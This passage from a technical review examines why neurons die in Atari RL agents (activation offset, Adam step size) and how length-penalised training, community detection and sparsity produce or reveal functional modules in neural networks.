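| Space Invaders | 31.5% | 1.61 | 1.34 | 35–44 |

According to the formula of Simon and colleagues, about 44 per cent of neurons start out dead for Pong, 7 per cent for Breakout and less than 0.1 per cent for Space Invaders. This ranks the games correctly, but the shares are much too low to explain the final counts. If the formula holds for these agents, many neurons must also die during training.

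The timing in the July study fits this account. The three Pong agents that ended with 5, 7 and 11 active neurons each had 14 after 5 million steps, when they were still losing almost every point. The counts settled within 30 million steps, but the scores became positive only 35 to 105 million steps later. If the counts reflected what an agent needs to play Pong, one would expect them to settle once the agent had learned to play.

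### Changing the count without changing the game

Norton then tested the explanation by changing the offset. In Pong, subtracting the average screen from every frame removes the bright background and keeps everything that moves. Six agents with fixed encoders trained on ordinary frames, and six with the same encoders trained on these "centred" frames. For this comparison, a neuron counts as live if it switches on for at least 1 per cent of frames.

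| Pong agents | Offset before training | Live neurons | Steps to a training score of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | 22.9–32.6 | 3–6 | not reached in 50 million |
| Centred frames | 0.69–0.76 | 59–63 | 3.3–4.6 million |

With the same game and rules, almost the whole layer stayed alive in one case and almost none of it in the other. Under the stricter rule from the July study, 38 to 53 neurons count as active on centred frames, still a large increase. Centring also changes the encoder's input, so Norton tried adding a fixed list of numbers to its output instead. Lowering the offset this way left 56 to 63 neurons alive, and raising it left 2 or 3.

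The offset also accounts for much of the difference between games. When Norton raised it slightly in Breakout, to 3.13, the median number of live neurons was 11. Raising it to the same level in Space Invaders, where it started much lower, gave a median of 12, whereas every Space Invaders agent without this change had at least 37. Raising the offset further in Breakout, to between 5 and 16, gave medians of 0 to 2, and the agents hardly learned to play.

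Most combinations of encoder and setting were run only once, and three runs of the same Breakout encoder differed by up to seven live neurons. One test that Norton had specified in advance also failed narrowly, because it required a rank correlation of −0.8 between offset and live neurons in Breakout and the result was −0.75. The Pong result is too large to be explained by differences between runs like those seen in Breakout. But Norton didn't repeat the silencing tests on these Pong agents, so nobody knows how many of their 59 to 63 live neurons they need.

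Trained encoders can change the offset themselves. In Pong, six of them lowered it from 24–34 to about 0.4. The number of live neurons first fell to 16–23, then rose to 63 or 64. Dead neurons can therefore recover when the layer below them changes, although Norton didn't test whether the falling offset caused the recovery.

### Other causes

In the agents, changing the offset also changed the overall size of the inputs, which could have killed neurons by itself. To separate the two effects, Norton trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the language model GPT-2, varying the offset while keeping the overall size constant. The share of dead units rose from 0.2 per cent at the normal offset to 99.1 per cent at eight times that offset. Most of the dead units had been alive at the start. This is evidence that the offset itself kills units, though it comes from a different kind of network.

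A second likely cause is how far one training step can move a neuron's total. Adam, the training method used here, changes each weight by at most about the learning rate, 0.00025, per step. If all the changes push the total the same way and the inputs are about 1, the total moves by roughly 0.00025 times the number of inputs. That is 0.78 for a neuron with 3,136 inputs in the first dense layer, and 0.016 for one with 64 inputs in the second. In Breakout, the first layer lost a median of 75 per cent of its neurons and the second lost 27 per cent. Other explanations also predict that the first layer would lose more, so the evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the offset.

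The task may still affect the number of live neurons. In one set of image classifiers, Norton kept the pictures and starting weights the same and made the classes harder to separate. The harder version left fewer live neurons in all 15 pairs of runs. In another set, with a different output layer, increasing the number of classes from 2 to 32 raised the median number of live neurons from 10 to 50. The number of live neurons is therefore not a reliable measure of a task's complexity, since it can fall or rise as the task gets harder.

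The number of live neurons is also a poor measure of how many an agent needs. When Norton divided the first dense layer's learning rate by 49, Breakout agents kept 36 to 46 live neurons instead of 9 to 26, but scored lower. The smaller learning rate may have slowed learning, so this doesn't prove that the extra neurons were useless. Centring the frames in Breakout also kept more neurons alive, with no clear change in average scores.

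A more direct test would be to train agents on centred Pong frames, with the first dense layer set to 2, 4, 8 or 16 neurons, and find the narrowest layer that still allows good play. On ordinary frames, a narrow layer might fail just because most of its neurons die.

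## Networks trained to keep connections short: separate modules inside a layer

Most of the agents described so far had no incentive to keep their units in separately wired groups. In the Sokoban network, for instance, the path channels for different directions constantly influence each other. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, created such an incentive by making long connections costly during training. In a small grid world, the agent's policy network developed one group of neurons for horizontal movement and another for vertical movement. (The version published at a 2025 conference is titled *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*.)

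### A price on length

Because the order of the neurons in a dense layer is arbitrary, their connections have no natural length. Brain-inspired modular training, the approach behind this work, gives every neuron a position and adds a penalty that grows with the length of its connections. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, applied it to recurrent networks. For the connections among hidden neurons, their training loss has the form

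loss = task error + λ × Σ |w| × (1 + A × d)

where w is a weight, d is the distance between the two neurons it connects, λ sets the strength of the whole penalty and A sets how much length matters. With A = 0, this is the ordinary L1 penalty, which pushes unneeded weights to zero wherever they are.

Liu and colleagues placed 400 hidden neurons on a 20 by 20 grid with sides of length 1, and used A = 1 and λ = 0.00001. Take two weights of 0.5. One connects neighbours, which are 0.05 apart, and the other connects neurons 12 grid steps apart, at a distance of 0.6. (The paper's printed formula would make these distances 20 times smaller, but its neuron positions and its plots fit the values used here.) Before multiplication by λ, the penalties are:

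- short connection: 0.5 × (1 + 0.05) = 0.525
- long connection: 0.5 × (1 + 0.6) = 0.8

Training penalises the long connection about 52 per cent more than the short one, so the long connection usually has to reduce the task error by more to be kept.

In a policy network without recurrence, connections run only from one layer to the next. Soligo and colleagues use distances that range from 1, for neurons directly opposite each other, to √2, for neurons at opposite ends of successive layers. This corresponds to

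d = √(1 + (xᵢ − xⱼ)²)

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the neurons' positions along their layers, between 0 and 1.

The method also swaps neurons within a layer during training. Suppose neuron P is at the left end of a layer and has its one strong connection to the right end of the next layer, while neuron Q is at the right end and connects to the left. Each connection has length √2, for a total of 2.83. If P and Q trade places and keep their weights, the total falls to 2 and the network computes the same function. Gradient descent alone would have trouble finding this arrangement, because it would have to weaken two useful connections and grow replacements, and the agent might play badly in the meantime. Liu and colleagues add swapping for the same reason, since a network that already works well would otherwise tend to keep its long connections.

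The loss doesn't specify what a group of neurons should do or how many groups there should be, so any division of labour has to come from the task.

### One group for each direction of movement

The grid world, which includes random events, comes from Minigrid, a collection of simple tasks in which an agent moves between squares. After training with the penalty, the groups for horizontal and vertical movement still shared input features in the first layer of weights but were independent in the later layers. Each later hidden layer therefore contains part of each group.

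Movement splits naturally by axis, because a step to the left doesn't change how far up or down the goal is. One group of units can compute scores for left and right while another computes scores for up and down, and the output then only has to compare them. The conference version also reports separate groups for different axes in a three-dimensional grid world. In Pong, where the paddle moves along a single axis, Soligo and colleagues found only one module.

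The separation is only partial in a second task, where the agent has to find a particular key. Both navigation groups kept using information about which key was the target. Suppose a red key is three squares to the left of the agent and a blue key is two squares above it. The agent should go left if the target is red and up if it is blue, so neither the horizontal nor the vertical group can give the right answer without information about the target's colour. The two groups can perform separate calculations on this shared input, but damage to the neurons that identify the key would impair both.

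### Finding the groups and testing them

In a small network, people can see the groups in a drawing of the weights. For larger networks, Soligo and colleagues use community detection, which divides a graph into groups with strong internal connections. The neurons are the points of the graph and the weights are its links. The usual measure of a division is the modularity score

Q = Σ over groups (share of connection strength inside the group − (share of connection ends in the group)²)

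The squared term is the share expected inside a group if the same connections joined neurons at random. For example, suppose two groups have 4 units of connection strength inside each and 2 units between them. Each group then contains 0.4 of the total strength and has half of the connection ends, so Q = 2 × (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.3. With no connections between the groups, Q would be 0.5, the maximum for two equal groups.

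The Louvain algorithm searches for a division with a high Q. It starts with each neuron in its own group, moves neurons one at a time into whichever neighbouring group raises Q most, then treats each group as a single point and repeats. The method suits layered networks poorly because its random baseline includes some links between neurons in the same layer, where none can exist. Soligo and colleagues therefore extended the algorithm with a measure they call correlation alignment.

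A group found this way is only a candidate module, since Q doesn't measure its function. To test what a module does, the team changed its weights before a run and observed the agent's behaviour. If a group handles horizontal movement, disabling it should leave the agent able to line up with its goal vertically but not horizontally, and disabling the other group should do the reverse. The interventions supported the roles the team had assigned to the groups.

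Testing in both directions is important because horizontal movement might have suffered from the first intervention simply by being the more fragile skill. The test works best on the later layers, because changing first-layer weights that both groups use could impair both kinds of movement.

Comparing the groups with random groups is a further safeguard. The results varied among the image classifiers that Hod and colleagues clustered. In one large network grouped by its weights, the damage score means that removing a group did about 1.5 times as much harm as removing a random one, but in a small convolutional network the figure was only about 0.7.

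### Does the network need the length penalty?

Liu and colleagues trained networks on 20 simple cognitive tasks, such as responding to a stimulus after a delay, using either no penalty, the L1 penalty, or the length penalty with swapping. They grouped neurons by how much their activity varied in each task, then checked whether neurons in the same group were close together. As a baseline, they shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times. Only the networks trained with the length penalty were clearly more clustered than the shuffled versions.

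An L1 network could fail the test even if its wiring for two functions were completely separate, because without a length penalty, positions have no effect on training and the neurons of each group are scattered at random. Swapping the positions of neurons in a trained L1 network to shorten its connections, without changing any weights, would reveal such groups. Liu and colleagues didn't try this, and they didn't test the length penalty without swapping either.

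Short connections need not make a network worse at its tasks. On the two-dimensional grid, networks with the length penalty made fewer errors than L1 networks with a similar number of active neurons. About 100 of the 400 neurons did most of the computation. When the neurons were arranged in a line, the two methods performed about equally well. These were supervised networks, which learn from correct answers, so the result doesn't show how much reward a reinforcement learning agent would lose.

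Sparsity can produce some specialisation even without a measure of distance between neurons. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to do five calculations, including a + b, ab and a², on the same two numbers. They removed each weight in turn, measured the effect on each calculation, and used the results to compute a score that is high when each important weight matters mainly to one calculation.

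| Strength of the L1 penalty | First layer of weights | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.278 | 0.375 | 0.277 |
| 1 | remained low | 0.440 | 0.481 |
| 5 | remained low | intermediate | 0.883 |

The pattern resembles the one in the grid-world agent, where the first layer of weights stayed shared and the later layers separated. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights but seldom removes them, had a much weaker effect. Sparse training helped some large Atari agents play better, and it might therefore also make their weights more specialised, but nobody has shown this.

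The design of the task probably helped. Each calculation had its own block of outputs, which favoured weights nearest the output that served only one calculation. Csordás and colleagues found that when their networks added or multiplied numbers through the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden ones. This finding and their results from networks that learned addition twice suggest that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves a network than on whether the calculations are alike.

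The same could apply to the grid-world agent. If it has separate inputs for horizontal and vertical position, and separate outputs for the scores of horizontal and vertical moves, the penalty only has to preserve this existing separation. A harder test would be to give the agent mixtures of the two coordinates, such as their sum and difference, and check whether the same groups appear.

### Ordinary agents

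Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, searched for communities of neurons in deep Q-networks trained without any pressure to form modules. One agent drove a taxi and another controlled a cleaning robot. The links in their graphs were correlations between the neurons' activations, not weights. They built a separate graph for each kind of situation and compared the communities across the graphs.

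| Agent | Situations compared | Modularity Q | Overlap of communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | finishing one job / two jobs | 0.29 / 0.25 | 97% |
| Taxi | critical / non-critical states | 0.25 / 0.23 | 93% |
| Cleaning robot | running out of energy / switching rooms wrongly | 0.37 / 0.35 | 95% |

A state counted as critical if the agent's highest and lowest action estimates were at least 100 apart. Gross and Spieker conclude that largely the same regions of the network handle critical and non-critical states. The algorithm finds the same communities repeatedly, but they don't specialise in one kind of state or the other.

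However, the graph for finishing one job comes from only 12 states, so two unrelated neurons will often have a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative. The Louvain algorithm also searches for the division with the highest Q, so it can find a positive value even in a random graph, and Gross and Spieker give no random baseline. They cut the connections from individual input features, such as the passenger's destination, rather than disabling a whole community. Cutting them made the taxi fail but provides little evidence about the communities.

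In other kinds of network, there is stronger evidence that sets of neurons specialise than that they are wired separately. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 46 tasks and six language models. For each task, the researchers found the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons and replaced their activations with those from another input. Replacing the activations for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4 per cent, but on tasks from other domains by less than 0.5 per cent. Those neurons have a causal role limited to one domain, which satisfies the functional half of the definition of a module. This result does not show whether they are also more strongly connected to each other than to the rest of the network.

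Functions can even be separable when no set of neurons is. Suppose two neurons carry

h₁ = x + y and h₂ = x − y

where x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances to a key. Silencing either neuron damages both kinds of information. But half the sum of the neurons is x and half their difference is y, so an experimenter can remove one of these directions and leave the other intact.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this kind of organisation in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They chose two tasks with little in common: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They then looked for one part of the network whose removal harmed only the first task and another whose removal harmed only the second. The score below is higher when the damage is more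 selective.

| What they removed | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus and tanh both transform a neuron's total input, but softplus outputs are always positive, while tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1. In the tanh networks, an improved search over sets of neurons raised the score only from 0.00 to 0.08, so a poor choice of neurons can't easily explain the failure. An agent without groups of specialised neurons could therefore still keep its functions apart along different directions in activation space, but these directions don't count as modules here because they are not groups of units.

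### How separate must the wiring be?

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) first built the separation into a network, then checked whether specialisation followed. Each of two groups of 100 neurons received its own handwritten digit. The network had to output the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise.

Each group could recognise its own digit independently, and the only information it needed from the other group was whether the other digit was odd or even.

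If p is the share of possible connections between the groups that exist, the modularity score of this network is

Q = (1 − p) / (2 × (1 + p))

At p = 0.11, Q is 0.40, which would normally count as very modular, but two of the three measures of specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49. That means p below 0.01, or fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. The third measure rose earlier, but only slightly until Q was about 0.4. With more connections than this, each group also carried a good deal of information about the other's digit.

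Their later study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), repeated the finding with groups of 25 neurons and examined what else affects specialisation. Specialisation was weaker when the two digits tended to be the same, because each group could then predict the other's digit from its own. It was also weaker when both groups received both digits. In that case, the groups specialised mainly when they were too small for either to recognise both digits.

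The last condition is the closest to an ordinary layer, where all units receive the same input. Its result suggests that a wide layer has little need to divide its work, though the networks were small, supervised and trained on a made-up task. The result also means that a visible gap in an agent's wiring is weak evidence of separate functions unless very few connections cross it.

*Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam, 2026) tests different degrees of separation between groups of neurons that communicate through brief pulses. Each network has one group for each action, a group that receives the observation and sometimes others that carry internal state. The agent's action depends on which action group the pulses reach. In "sealed" networks, the action groups have no connections to each other. In "partial" networks, a connection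 between groups exists with a probability of 5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent within a group. A third version uses a learning rule that discourages pulses from leaving their group.

On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, this learning rule raised the average return during training by 65 to 87 points over the same network without it. With two of the three types of neuron tested, it did as well as sealing the groups. But the best degree of separation depended on the task. Sealing helped most on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, while all three versions did about equally well on Lunar Lander.

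Networks of this kind also beat a version without recurrent groups on CartPole and Lunar Lander, and matched it on Acrobot. Since the degree of separation made little difference on Lunar Lander, the gain there may come from the recurrent connections rather than modularity. The researchers assigned each group its action in advance, so the experiment can't show that modules arise by themselves.

### Similar units and modules

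Units are similar if they respond alike, and they form a module if they share connections and a function. Suppose two neurons in the key-finding agent both track the horizontal distance to the target. One sends its output to neurons that determine whether the agent moves left or right, and the other to neurons that estimate how long the level will take. The two respond almost identically but belong to different modules. The horizontal module may also contain one neuron that detects a key on the right and another that detects a wall on the right. Their activations may be unrelated, but they belong to the same module because both influence whether the agent moves left or right.

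The maze agent's eleven cheese channels are a set of similar units in this sense. They would form a module only if their connections also set them apart from the other 117 channels in the layer, and their shared response to cheese doesn't show whether they do.

Liu and colleagues point out that groups based on similar activity may reflect correlations in the input and disappear when those correlations change. For example, if every coin in a game sits on a platform, coin detectors and platform detectors will be active together. In a level with floating coins, their activity will no longer match, even though no weight has changed. Groups based on connections don't change with the input, which is a reason to prefer weights to activations when looking for modules.

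Modules can reduce redundancy or add to it. A penalty on connections increases the training loss for every duplicate neuron, which pushes training to remove duplicates. But two separate groups that need the same information must either share a source, as the navigation groups do with the key's identity, or each compute it, as the two addition mechanisms did. The more heavily connections between groups are penalised, the more training favours separate computation.
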